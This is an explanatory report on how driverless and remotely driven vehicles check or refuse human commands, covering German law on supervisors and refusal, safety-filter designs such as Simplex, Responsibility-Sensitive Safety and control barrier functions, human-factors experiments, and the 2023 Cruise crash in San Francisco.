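Under the ordinance, the delay is the time from when the camera captures the picture until the screen fully displays it, plus the time a command takes to travel from the controls to the vehicle's steering or brakes. This total excludes the driver's reaction time and may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the driver slows down. At 35 mph, a vehicle travels about 3.1 metres in 0.2 seconds.

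If the delay is longer, the control station calculates a lower speed at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay.

At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the permitted speed to 40 km/h. If the delay persists once the driver has reached that speed, the system recalculates from 40 and lowers the limit to 32 km/h. The limit keeps falling towards a very low speed while the connection stays slow. With a half-second delay, a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph would first have to slow to 4 mph.

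Of the round-trip times in the table, only May Mobility's fastest would meet the 0.2-second limit, and the companies may not have measured everything that the German definition includes. When the delay exceeds the limit, the control station displays the lower speed and warns the driver, who then has to slow down safely. The ordinance leaves this step to the driver instead of requiring an automatic refusal, perhaps because sudden braking in traffic could itself cause a crash.

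#### When the link fails

If the connection is lost, the vehicle itself must detect the failure and reach the minimal risk condition without endangering other road users, if possible by stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. The same applies if a system needed for driving breaks down. The ordinance accepts simpler automatic functions for this stop than driverless travel would require. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and corrected the cause.

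This rule is demanding for a vehicle that has just lost its driver. A simple system may be able to brake in its lane but not to cross two lanes of traffic to a lay-by. The ordinance requires the safest place possible, which can still be a live lane.

Every remotely driven vehicle must also have automatic emergency braking, and on motorways it needs a lane-keeping system. Emergency braking must work separately from the function that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The operator and any passengers each have an emergency stop switch. As written, German law therefore settles two points that Tesla's letter leaves open, emergency braking and the loss of the link. It refers to the United Nations rules for ordinary emergency braking systems and sets no procedure of its own for an obstacle that exists only in the sensor data.

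How well these rules work on the road is still unknown. Each keeper must have independent researchers study the effects on traffic and on the remote drivers, with annual interim reports and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration. The earliest final reports under the ordinance would be due in December 2028.

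## Germany: a law that obliges the vehicle to refuse

Germany regulates driverless vehicles separately from remotely driven ones. A driverless vehicle does all its own steering, with nobody steering from a seat inside or from a control station, according to *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, the federal government's summary of the rules. A technical supervisor outside the vehicle can approve or set manoeuvres for it and can switch the driving function off. If the supervisor sets a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the law obliges the vehicle to refuse it.

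Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), makes the vehicle's ability to refuse a command a condition of operation. Parliament added the rules for driverless vehicles to the Act in 2021. An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), supplies the technical detail. The later ordinance on remote driving did not change the Act's rules, at least in the draft that the European Commission (2024) published.

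### The vehicle's decision procedure

Section 1e(2) lists ten things that the equipment of a driverless vehicle must be able to do. Five of them determine how it deals with the people who can command it:

1. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it brings itself to the minimal risk condition (no. 3).
2. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them (no. 4).
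3. If the supervisor sets a manoeuvre, the vehicle checks it. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and enters the minimal risk condition instead (no. 5).
4. The supervisor or anyone on board can deactivate the driving function at any time, and the vehicle then brings itself to the minimal risk condition (no. 8).
5. The vehicle does the same if its radio link fails or somebody gains access to the link without permission (no. 10).

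The Act defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on.

Under section 1e(3), a supervisor can set a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot manage a situation alone. The vehicle signals in good time that it needs an instruction, then carries it out by itself.

When the vehicle displays a manoeuvre, the supervisor must assess it, and must authorise the vehicle to perform it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function as soon as the vehicle signals the need, and contact the passengers immediately once the vehicle has entered the minimal risk condition. Nobody has to watch the vehicle continuously, and one supervisor may oversee several vehicles.

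The government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), did not include road safety as a condition in the supervisor's duty to release a manoeuvre. Parliament's transport committee added that condition in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Bundestag, 2021). The committee also rewrote several of the vehicle's duties but left no. 5 unchanged.

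The government explained no. 5 only briefly. It said that the equipment may not simply carry out every manoeuvre the supervisor sets, and that the rule also supports no. 2, which requires the vehicle to obey traffic law and have a system for avoiding accidents. Its reasons do not cover how the vehicle should recognise a dangerous order.

### A fallen tree and a cyclist

Suppose a tree has fallen across one lane of a two-lane road with a solid centre line. A driverless shuttle stops behind the tree because it would have to cross the line to get past. The supervisor sees an empty road on the camera images and orders the shuttle to go round the tree at 10 km/h. This would keep the shuttle in the oncoming lane for 25 metres, or 9 seconds. Just before the shuttle sets off, its sensors detect a cyclist 60 metres away, coming towards it at 20 km/h.

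The shuttle and the cyclist would approach each other at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) and meet after about 7 seconds, while the shuttle was still on the wrong side of the road. The shuttle must reject the order, even though the supervisor was entitled to give it and the road looked clear a moment earlier.

With the cyclist 90 metres away, the shuttle would return to its own lane without a collision. But the cyclist would then be only 15 metres ahead, less than two seconds from an impact. The Act does not settle whether that margin endangers the cyclist.

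The 2022 ordinance contains a figure that could help. When the vehicle has to give way to somebody, it must keep a calculated time to impact of more than three seconds, unless the manufacturer justifies and documents another value. For the shuttle, this would mean setting off only if the cyclist was more than 100 metres away:

25 m (shuttle's path) + 50 m (cyclist's path in 9 s) + 25 m (3 s at 8.3 m/s) = 100 m.

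The ordinance gives pedestrian crossings and junctions as examples of where to give way. It does not mention obstacles, although a driver passing one must also give way to oncoming traffic.

After refusing, the shuttle stays behind the tree with its hazard lights on. A human driver would let the cyclist go by and then set off, but No. 5 requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk condition rather than wait for a gap. Before the supervisor may end that condition, the ordinance requires an inquiry into what triggered it and whether it was necessary, with a written record of the result. A vehicle without conventional controls cannot leave the condition by itself.

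This is a cumbersome response to a cyclist who will be gone within seconds. A manufacturer might avoid it by treating the manoeuvre as "go round the tree when the road is clear", so that waiting for the cyclist is part of carrying out the order. The Act neither provides for this reading nor rules it out.

### Who judges the law and who judges the danger

No. 5 does not oblige the shuttle to refuse an order merely because it involves crossing a solid line. The government expected supervisors to approve manoeuvres that break a general rule but are acceptable in the situation. Its examples include using the oncoming lane to get round a crashed vehicle, passing a traffic light that is stuck on red, and driving slowly to the next lay-by so that passengers don't have to get out on the hard shoulder.

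The person therefore decides whether an exception to a traffic rule is justified, and the vehicle can refuse the manoeuvre if it is dangerous. This division suits the software, which can check a path for collisions more easily than it can judge whether crossing a solid line is justified.

The division would have protected less against the mistake in Austin, because No. 5 applies when the supervisor sets a manoeuvre, and the Waymo agent only answered a question about the bus. No. 2 would still have required a German vehicle to obey traffic law, but the false answer could have made that safeguard fail too.

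The German procedure might also have helped because, under no. 4, a vehicle that cannot lawfully continue proposes a manoeuvre. Someone asked to approve "drive past the bus" may look more carefully than someone asked whether the bus's signals are on. But the Act does not forbid a vehicle from asking factual questions, and a false answer could keep it from detecting that it needs approval.

### Why stopping needs no permission

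The Act gives the vehicle no grounds for refusing a command to stop. The bill let only the supervisor give this command, but the transport committee extended that power to passengers, so an untrained passenger can stop the shuttle. An order to move must first pass a check, even if it comes from a qualified supervisor.

This asymmetry makes sense because wrongly refusing to go round the tree would only delay the shuttle's passengers, while wrongly refusing to stop could run somebody over. People are also most likely to press the stop button when the vehicle has missed something. A check before stopping would rely on the same sensors that had missed it, so it would probably find no reason to stop.

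After someone deactivates the driving function, the vehicle must still find the safest possible place and stop there, so some of its driving software has to keep working. The government explained that the vehicle need not brake hard in every case but should stop at the next opportunity, depending on how serious the fault is. A supervisor who presses the button because a child is in the road might therefore get a gentler stop than intended, unless the vehicle detects the child and makes an emergency stop by itself.

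No. 10 applies the same caution to the radio link. The government expected vehicles to have a second connection that takes over when one fails, so a brief gap in one mobile network should not stop the fleet. But someone who jams every connection could stop all the vehicles in an area without sending a valid command. The rule leaves this danger in place to keep an intruder from moving the vehicles. The manufacturer must report unauthorised access to the Federal Motor Transport Authority immediately.

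### Why the supervisor must be a natural person

The requirement for a supervisor comes partly from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. In a conventional vehicle, the driver makes sure it stops when necessary, and a driverless vehicle needs some other way to guarantee this.

The government relied on a resolution that the United Nations' Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety adopted in 2018. It read the resolution to mean that a driverless vehicle is compatible with the Convention if a person can deactivate it, from inside or from any distance outside, and if the system and its users meet the resolution's other recommendations. The government concluded that no. 8 satisfies the Convention. The *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, still lists technical supervision "in line with" the Convention as one of the principles of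 the 2021 reform, along with "no driver" and "no remote driving".

The Convention explains the command to stop better than the command to move. The government justified the power to release manoeuvres mainly on practical grounds, because a vehicle that strictly obeys every traffic rule can get stuck behind an obstacle that human drivers would pass by cooperating.

The Act also requires the supervisor to be a natural person, which excludes companies. The government explained that an institution's internal organisation could interfere with the supervisor's duties. If a company held the role, the decision about the tree might pass between a dispatcher, a shift manager and a software team, with none of them clearly obliged to make it.

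The ordinance requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training by the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the right class of vehicle. As with remote drivers, a candidate with more than three penalty points is ineligible.

There is a reasonable case for letting a company take the role. A fleet that runs day and night always needs somebody ready, and a company can organise shifts and replace an engineer who resigns. An authority could also inspect the company's staffing, working hours and software, which may affect safety more than one engineer's degree.

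However, the ordinance already meets much of this need. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor can use other suitable people who have at least three years' professional experience with transport or motor vehicles. They need not be engineers, but they must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Anyone who releases manoeuvres also needs a driving licence. An operator can therefore run a control room in shifts while a named engineer remains responsible. Replacing that engineer with a company would make staffing easier, but it would remove the personal duty that the government wanted to protect. In any case, the keeper must insure the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021) and is usually liable for the supervisor's mistakes.

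### What the keeper must record

Section 1g of the Act requires the keeper to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes. The same applies to accidents and near misses, unplanned lane changes or swerves, and disruptions to the service. The Act lists thirteen kinds of data, including:

- the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration;
- the number and times of manoeuvres that the supervisor released;
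- the delay and bandwidth of the connection;
- the state of the safety systems, and what triggered them;
- commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside.

The last item is broad enough to cover a one-word answer like the one in Austin. The list has no separate entry for a refusal or the reason for it. An investigator could find out what the supervisor ordered at the tree, but might have to infer from the other data why the shuttle did not move.

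The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data when it needs them to supervise safe operation. It could use them to find out how often German supervisors release manoeuvres, a close equivalent of the figure that all seven American companies withheld from Markey. It can also share data that contain no personal information with universities for research. The transport committee gave injured people a right to request data they need for a claim.

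The keeper, who may be liable for an accident, therefore also holds the evidence about it. Parliament left storage with the keeper, although one statement submitted to the Bundestag had argued that a neutral body should hold the data and receive them continuously from a sample of vehicles.

### What "endanger" leaves open

The Act does not define how likely or how serious a danger must be before the vehicle has to refuse. Almost any movement carries some risk, so a vehicle that refused every manoeuvre with a measurable risk would never go round the tree. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a threshold, and two vehicles that comply with the law could respond differently to the cyclist at 90 metres.

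The Act also doesn't settle what the vehicle should do when it lacks information. In the government's example of a light stuck on red, suppose the supervisor is mistaken and the light is just slow to change. The vehicle needs 6 seconds to cross the junction, and cars with a green light approach from the side at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). To cross with a 3-second margin, the vehicle would need a clear view of about 125 metres along the side road. If a building blocks the view after 40 metres, the sensors may find no danger even though a car is approaching.

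No. 5 obliges the vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre that "would endanger" people. On a narrow reading, an empty stretch of 40 metres gives no reason to refuse. On a cautious reading, the vehicle would have to establish that the crossing is safe, which it could not do at this junction. The cautious reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because hidden traffic is also what the supervisor is most likely to miss. But it would leave many vehicles waiting at broken lights in built-up streets.

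It is unclear whether the rule protects the vehicle's own passengers. No. 5 mentions people taking part in traffic and people who are not involved, whereas the definition of the minimal risk condition names vehicle occupants separately, because the transport committee added them. A court could still count passengers as people taking part in traffic. Otherwise, oddly, a vehicle would have to refuse an order that endangered a pedestrian but could accept one that endangered its passengers. No. 5 does not cover damage to a parked car or a fence, but the general duty under no. 2 to avoid and reduce harm does.

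### Who certifies the check

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e(2). It also submits a safety concept, an operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios. The authority examines these documents and chooses tests from the catalogue, including drives in real traffic. It can delegate the examination to outside experts. Testers may deliberately cause faults in the equipment. The tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven vehicles.

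The ordinance's list of functional requirements has no separate entry for checking a supervisor's order. The closest entry is a general duty to avoid collisions by emergency braking or by swerving without endangering others. No. 5 requires the vehicle to check the manoeuvre and not carry it out, so a proper test would show whether the shuttle refuses before it crosses the line. A manufacturer might argue that the general duty is enough because the shuttle would brake for the cyclist anyway, but by then it could be standing in the oncoming lane.

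The authority can recheck vehicles after approval and require the manufacturer to give it access to software and algorithms. It must withdraw the approval if the vehicles no longer meet section 1e(2). Changes to an approved vehicle need the authority's permission before use. This requirement would probably have covered an update like the one behind Waymo's school bus recall, but prior approval would have helped only if somebody had tested for that fault.

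A manufacturer can now use a European type approval under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 instead of the German one. The duty to refuse still applies, because the German conditions are cumulative and the vehicle needs every capability in section 1e(2) to operate in Germany. But the Act ties only the German approval expressly to those capabilities, so for a vehicle with European approval, the manufacturer's declaration might be the main evidence that the check works.

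In the transport committee's version, vehicles built or equipped for official tasks in services such as the armed forces, police, fire and rescue may depart from the technical rules as far as strictly necessary. A driverless fire engine could therefore have a weaker duty to refuse than a shuttle, provided its operator takes due account of public safety.

### When stopping also endangers someone

Under the procedure, the vehicle responds to every dangerous order with the minimal risk condition, but the safest possible place to stop may still be dangerous. Suppose the shuttle has stopped just beyond a blind bend, where the next car could hit it from behind. The supervisor orders it forward to a lay-by, along a route that passes close to a pedestrian.

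If the manoeuvre would endanger the pedestrian, no. 5 requires the shuttle to refuse, however dangerous its present position is. The rule does not require the vehicle to compare the two risks. No. 2 gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics such as age, but it does not specify how to weigh a small risk to one pedestrian against a larger risk to several passengers.

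Arguably, the shuttle has not reached the minimal risk condition while it can still get to a safer place. It would then have to look for its own path to the lay-by, perhaps driving more slowly and keeping further from the pedestrian. This is probably the most sensible reading, but it helps only if the software can find one.

If it can't, somebody has to go to the vehicle, and the passengers wait beyond the bend until staff arrive. Under the ordinance, the vehicle must be removed from the road immediately if its stop endangers traffic. Staff may steer it from outside, at no more than walking pace, using a remote control that works within six metres. The supervisor may investigate the cause afterwards from the stored data.

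## How a machine can check a command before acting on it

German law requires a driverless vehicle to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the method to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can put a small, well-tested program between the command and the brakes, or have the machine reason about whether it should obey the person giving the command. The vehicle can also check whether that person is still seeing the right picture of the road.

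### The safety filter

A safety filter checks every command before it reaches the steering and brakes, and replaces dangerous ones with a safe action. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which lets an unproven controller run the system as long as a simpler, trusted one can still take over safely. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

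The design has three parts. The unproven controller does the normal work. The safe controller does something simple, such as braking to a stop, even if that slows the journey. A monitor checks the system and each proposed action, and switches to the safe controller when the action would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up in a predefined manoeuvre.

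The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor for vehicles that calculates the area the car could reach over a short time if it carried out the proposed action. It does the same for another vehicle, assuming that vehicle keeps its speed and direction. If the two areas overlap, or the car's area touches an obstacle, the safe controller takes over. The assumption about the other vehicle is the weak point, because it fails when, for example, a van suddenly pulls out.

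In a remotely operated vehicle, the human operator takes the place of the unproven controller. Nobody can prove that a tired operator will always steer correctly, but engineers can test a short program that compares distances and applies the brakes. The system's safety then depends on the monitor and the safe controller.

### The minimum safe distance

The monitor needs a rule for when a command becomes dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give one for a car that approaches another from behind. They wrote it at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The model requires that a car never cause a crash, provided other drivers behave within reasonable limits. The car could still be in a crash that others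 cause, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

The minimum distance to the vehicle in front is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c,

where v is the speed of the rear car, t its response time, a its greatest possible acceleration during that time and b the braking it will at least achieve afterwards. The front vehicle travels at speed u and brakes no harder than c. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance that the front vehicle covers while it brakes. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

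Suppose a remote operator tells a car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph) to keep advancing towards a stationary vehicle. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the possible acceleration 2 m/s² and the braking 4 m/s². The last term is zero because the vehicle in front is not moving, which leaves

- 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres before braking starts;
- 11² ÷ (2 × 4) = 15.125 metres of braking from 11 m/s.

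The car needs about 20.4 metres. If the gap is 15 metres, the filter refuses the command and brakes.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the model allows any behaviour during the response time, so the calculation has to assume the worst case, which is that a car facing an obstacle accelerates fully. This assumption suits remote driving well, because the operator may be pressing the accelerator when the filter intervenes.

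In this example, a refusal at 15 metres could already be too late. Even without accelerating, the car would cover 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, or 17.5 metres in total. It would avoid the collision only if it responded faster or braked harder than the model assumes. The filter therefore has to check the gap continuously, not only when a new command arrives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start the response time when the gap becomes too short, here at 20.4 metres. They also forbid a stationary car from setting off while the gap is too short. The formula requires a gap of less than 40 centimetres from a standstill, so an operator could still creep forward in a tight space.

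If the car follows these rules, it will provably never hit the vehicle in front, as long as that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than c. When both cars travel at 10 m/s, the minimum distance is 14.1 metres if c is 8 m/s², and it approaches 20.4 metres as c rises. At that limit the car treats all moving traffic as if it were standing still, which is safer but would block the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as c, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

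For vehicles approaching each other, the model adds their stopping distances. With the same response time, acceleration and braking for the German shuttle and the cyclist in the oncoming lane, the sum is about 12 metres. Under this rule alone, the shuttle could set off around the fallen tree with the cyclist 60 metres away, and would brake only once it was on the wrong side of the road. The model's separate right-of-way rule would have to prevent this. A filter that only measures distances would not satisfy German law.

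### Adjusting a command instead of refusing it

Simplex switches abruptly from the person's command to the safe action. Filters that use control barrier functions can change the command a little instead. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the vehicle is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. In a simple case, h is the distance left before the car enters a forbidden zone around a parked van, and γ is 0.5 per second. With 10 metres left, the car may approach at up to 5 m/s, and with 2 metres left at up to 1 m/s. An operator who asks for 3 m/s gets it at first and is then slowed down. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the person asked for.

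Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay-Compensated Safety Filtering*, built such a filter for remotely driven cars. It draws an elliptical forbidden zone around a surrounding vehicle and adjusts the throttle, brake and steering directly. The driver's commands arrive late, so the software first uses the delayed signal to estimate what the driver is commanding now. The team reports that the system kept the car safe in a detailed simulation during aggressive manoeuvres and communication delays. But the design assumes that commands always arrive with the same delay, and it leaves out the delay in the video sent to the driver. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the system would work if a mobile connection suddenly slowed down.

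The filter could also run in the control room. *Where to Put Safety?* (2026) compares a filter on the machine, which considers only the present moment, with safety limits built into a remote controller that plans ahead. But if the check in the earlier example ran in the control room and the network added half a second, the response time would double and the minimum distance would rise from 20.4 to 29 metres. A lost connection would remove the check. Remote planning may be useful, but the last check before the brakes should be on board the machine.

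### Refusing for a reason

A filter doesn't consider who gave the command or why. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, designed a robot that does. Before it accepts a spoken order, it tests five conditions:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Does the speaker's role oblige it to?
5. Would doing it violate a norm?

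An order for a shuttle to reverse out of a blocked street could fail any of these tests. The shuttle might lack a reversing function, have a broken rear sensor, or be letting a passenger out. The order might come from someone authorised only to answer questions, or a child might be behind the shuttle. Each case calls for a different response from the person in the control room.

The researchers wrote the last two conditions as logical rules. The robot adopts a goal if the role of the person giving the order obliges it to and no rule permits it to decline. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain others. The robot may decline any action that could harm someone or itself.

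In one demonstration, the system ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a table. The robot sat down and stood up on command. When a person told it to walk forward, it accepted the goal at first because it had no information about any danger. The walking routine then switched on the sonar, which found no surface ahead, so the robot refused and gave that reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot refused before starting the routine, because it had stored the missing surface as a fact and its rules now classed walking forward as unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot agreed and walked forward at the next order. In other demonstrations, it refused to walk into an obstacle and refused an order from somebody without the right role.

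If the car explains that it is refusing because it has detected an object six metres ahead, the assistant can look for the object. An assistant who only sees that the car isn't moving may send the same command again. But the robot at the table couldn't check whether the person was able to catch it, so a one-sentence promise was enough to cancel its refusal, as in Austin.

Briggs and Scheutz present their work as a proof of concept. They wrote the explanations by hand for particular kinds of failure and left systematic tests for later. A strict reading of their rule about harm would also forbid almost all driving, so a car would still need a threshold like the minimum distance. A follow-up by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, treats how a robot phrases its refusal as a separate research problem.

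### Checking the person's picture of the scene

A sensible answer can be dangerous if the scene has changed since the camera image was taken. To guard against this, the car can attach the time to each image. The assistant's workstation returns that time with the answer, and the car compares it with its own clock. If the limit is one second and the image is four seconds old, the car discards the answer and sends a new request. Both times come from the car's clock, so the control room's clock doesn't need to match. The clocks do need to match to measure the delay in each direction separately, and Shi and colleagues suggest that an on-board safety unit could synchronise them.

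The remote-driving test system in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) timestamps both perception data and control signals, then adds network delay to measure how lane keeping deteriorates. A vehicle could use the same timestamps to reject commands that arrive too late. An order to go that is delayed by several seconds should expire, because a pedestrian might have stepped out in the meantime, but a late order to stop is usually still worth obeying.

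A remote operator's judgement can be out of date by the time the car receives it, even if the image they were sent was current. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml (2026) asked 18 people to help an automated vehicle through six recorded traffic scenes. On average, they took 28 seconds to classify an obstacle and 36 seconds to set waypoints around it. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers about 155 metres in 28 seconds. Trained staff are probably faster, but just before it moves, the car should still compare the current scene with the scene when it requested help. If a cyclist has appeared since then, the car should not act on the old answer.

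The car can also compare the answer with its sensor data and ask about any contradiction. This is one of the changes that could have helped in Austin. The comparison works best when the person and the sensors have different strengths. Lidar measures distance precisely, while a person is better at recognising objects.

A second assistant adds less protection if both people can be misled in the same way. If each makes a mistake once in a hundred answers, and a tenth of those mistakes come from a shared cause such as a dirty lens, both would be wrong about once in 900 answers instead of once in ten thousand:

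0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011.

Showing the second assistant a different camera view might therefore help more than adding a third assistant who looks at the same one.

### What experiments with people have found

Recent experiments in which software modified people's commands have mostly used small robots. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), ten participants steered a legged robot past obstacles, with and without automatic help. The help roughly halved their effort, as measured from their control inputs, and nine of the ten preferred it for long periods of work. They took about as long either way (26.4 seconds with help and 24.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance). The study found no statistically significant gain in safety, although ten people may be too few to show one.

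Software that changes commands can also hinder the operator. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), people guided a simulated robot by keyboard while the software combined their commands with its own prediction of where they wanted to go. Participants noticed that it sometimes overrode them, and the robot failed to reach the goal in 2.7 per cent of runs. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared continuously shared control of a telepresence robot with a button that switches between manual and autonomous control, and found similar outcomes. That is a point in favour of the button, which makes it clear who was steering.

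Studies of road vehicles have focused on the methods people use to help the vehicle. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants handled up to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles at roadworks. They could plan a path, guide the vehicle along a trajectory or set waypoints. They preferred path planning and resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance.

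Nick and colleagues included a simpler method, in which the participant labels the obstacle "free", "static object" or "dynamic object". It produced the lowest workload, 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 21, compared with 6.2 for waypoints and 6.9 for drawing a trajectory. This is a problem for safety because the input that people find easiest is also the hardest for the vehicle to check. The study measured time, workload and usability, but not how often the answers were correct, which designers would need to know to decide how far a vehicle should trust an answer.

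### The two kinds of error

A check can fail by letting the vehicle carry out a dangerous command or by refusing a safe one. With a single threshold, reducing one error increases the other. Suppose the measurements made by the car that needs 20.4 metres scatter around the true gap with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The table shows what happens when the true gap is a metre too short and when it is a metre longer than necessary.

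| Measured gap the filter requires | True gap 19.4 m: wrongly accepted | True gap 21.4 m: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20.4 m | 16% | 16% |
| 21.4 m | 2% | 50% |
| 22.4 m | 0.1% | 84% |

Raising the threshold by two metres almost eliminates the dangerous error, but the car then refuses most safe commands at 21.4 metres. Better information reduces both errors. If the standard deviation were half a metre, a threshold of 20.4 metres would give an error rate of about 2 per cent in both columns.

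In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a person remotely controlled a robot arm holding an open bag of sweets. When the person pulled the bag up sharply, a filter blocked the movement, which would have spilled the sweets. When the person moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the arm. In a similar experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to training with yes-or-no labels for failure, which produces a filter that cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones until failure is imminent.

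A guarantee that a filter will rarely miss danger may not limit how often it wrongly refuses safe commands. Zhang and colleagues built a system with an alarm that calls the remote driver when danger approaches. Its chance of missing a dangerous situation is at most ε + 1/(1 + N), where ε is a tolerance the designer sets and N is the number of dangerous situations in the calibration data. With ε at 5 per cent and 99 such situations, it would miss at most 6 per cent, provided the new traffic resembles the calibration data. An alarm that rang constantly would meet the same guarantee, so anyone assessing a filter should also ask for its rate of wrong refusals.

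The right threshold for accepting a command depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how much money it costs. On an empty street, wrongly refusing a command wastes a minute, while wrongly accepting one could kill someone. This is a reason to make the filter strict, but not so strict that staff look for ways to switch it off.

### When the vehicle's own perception is in doubt

These calculations assume that the vehicle knows what is in front of it. Suppose a car detects a dark shape 15 metres ahead, cannot tell whether it is a low obstacle or a shadow, and asks for help. The car needs 20.4 metres to approach an obstacle at 10 m/s but no distance for a shadow, and the formula cannot determine which one the shape is.

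A safety filter cannot tell whether the assistant is right either, because it relies on the same perception. Hans and Walter write that an assistant's input "merely replaces the perception input" and leaves the rest of the software unchanged. If the assistant wrongly answers "shadow", the filter removes the obstacle from its calculation, which is then correct for the wrong input and shows a free path. A filter that kept using the original perception input would block the car even when the assistant was right, as the emergency braking did in front of the steam cloud.

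Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems that can detect any given object, so a radar could still stop the car when the camera's reading is uncertain. Railway signalling can avoid much of this uncertainty because equipment on the track detects which sections are occupied.

The car can also treat the shape as a solid obstacle, approach it slowly and examine it again from closer up, without relying on anyone's answer. At 2 m/s, the formula requires a gap of only 2.4 metres. This helps when the car is unsure whether something is there, but it would not have helped in Austin, where the car needed to know whether the bus's signals were on.

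## When the safe stop does harm, and what police and firefighters may command

A driverless car that refuses a command, or cannot work out how to continue, normally stops in a safe place. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street while pulling over to make such a stop. Two years later, during a power cut in the same city, Waymo cars stood in traffic waiting for staff to confirm that they could go. California has since given police and firefighters more power over driverless cars.

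### The crash at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at just under 19 mph, 2.9 seconds after the first impact. The Nissan's driver fled.

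Cruise (2024) released an investigation that it and General Motors had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's timings start when the Cruise car hit the woman:

- at 0.23 seconds, the left front wheel ran over her;
- at 1.78 seconds, the car stopped;
- at 1.83 seconds, it started moving again, with the woman underneath;
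- at 3.8 seconds, traction control cut in because her body was resisting the car's motion;
- at 5.8 seconds, the software registered the mismatch between the wheels as a fault and began to stop the car;
- at 8.8 seconds, the car came to rest, about 20 feet further on.

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a severe collision and to move to the outermost lane, out of active traffic, after a milder one. The software judged severity partly by which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side impact and chose the response for a milder collision.

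The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software calculated that the car still had to move. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Preventing the second movement would have required detecting where she was. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have helped, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

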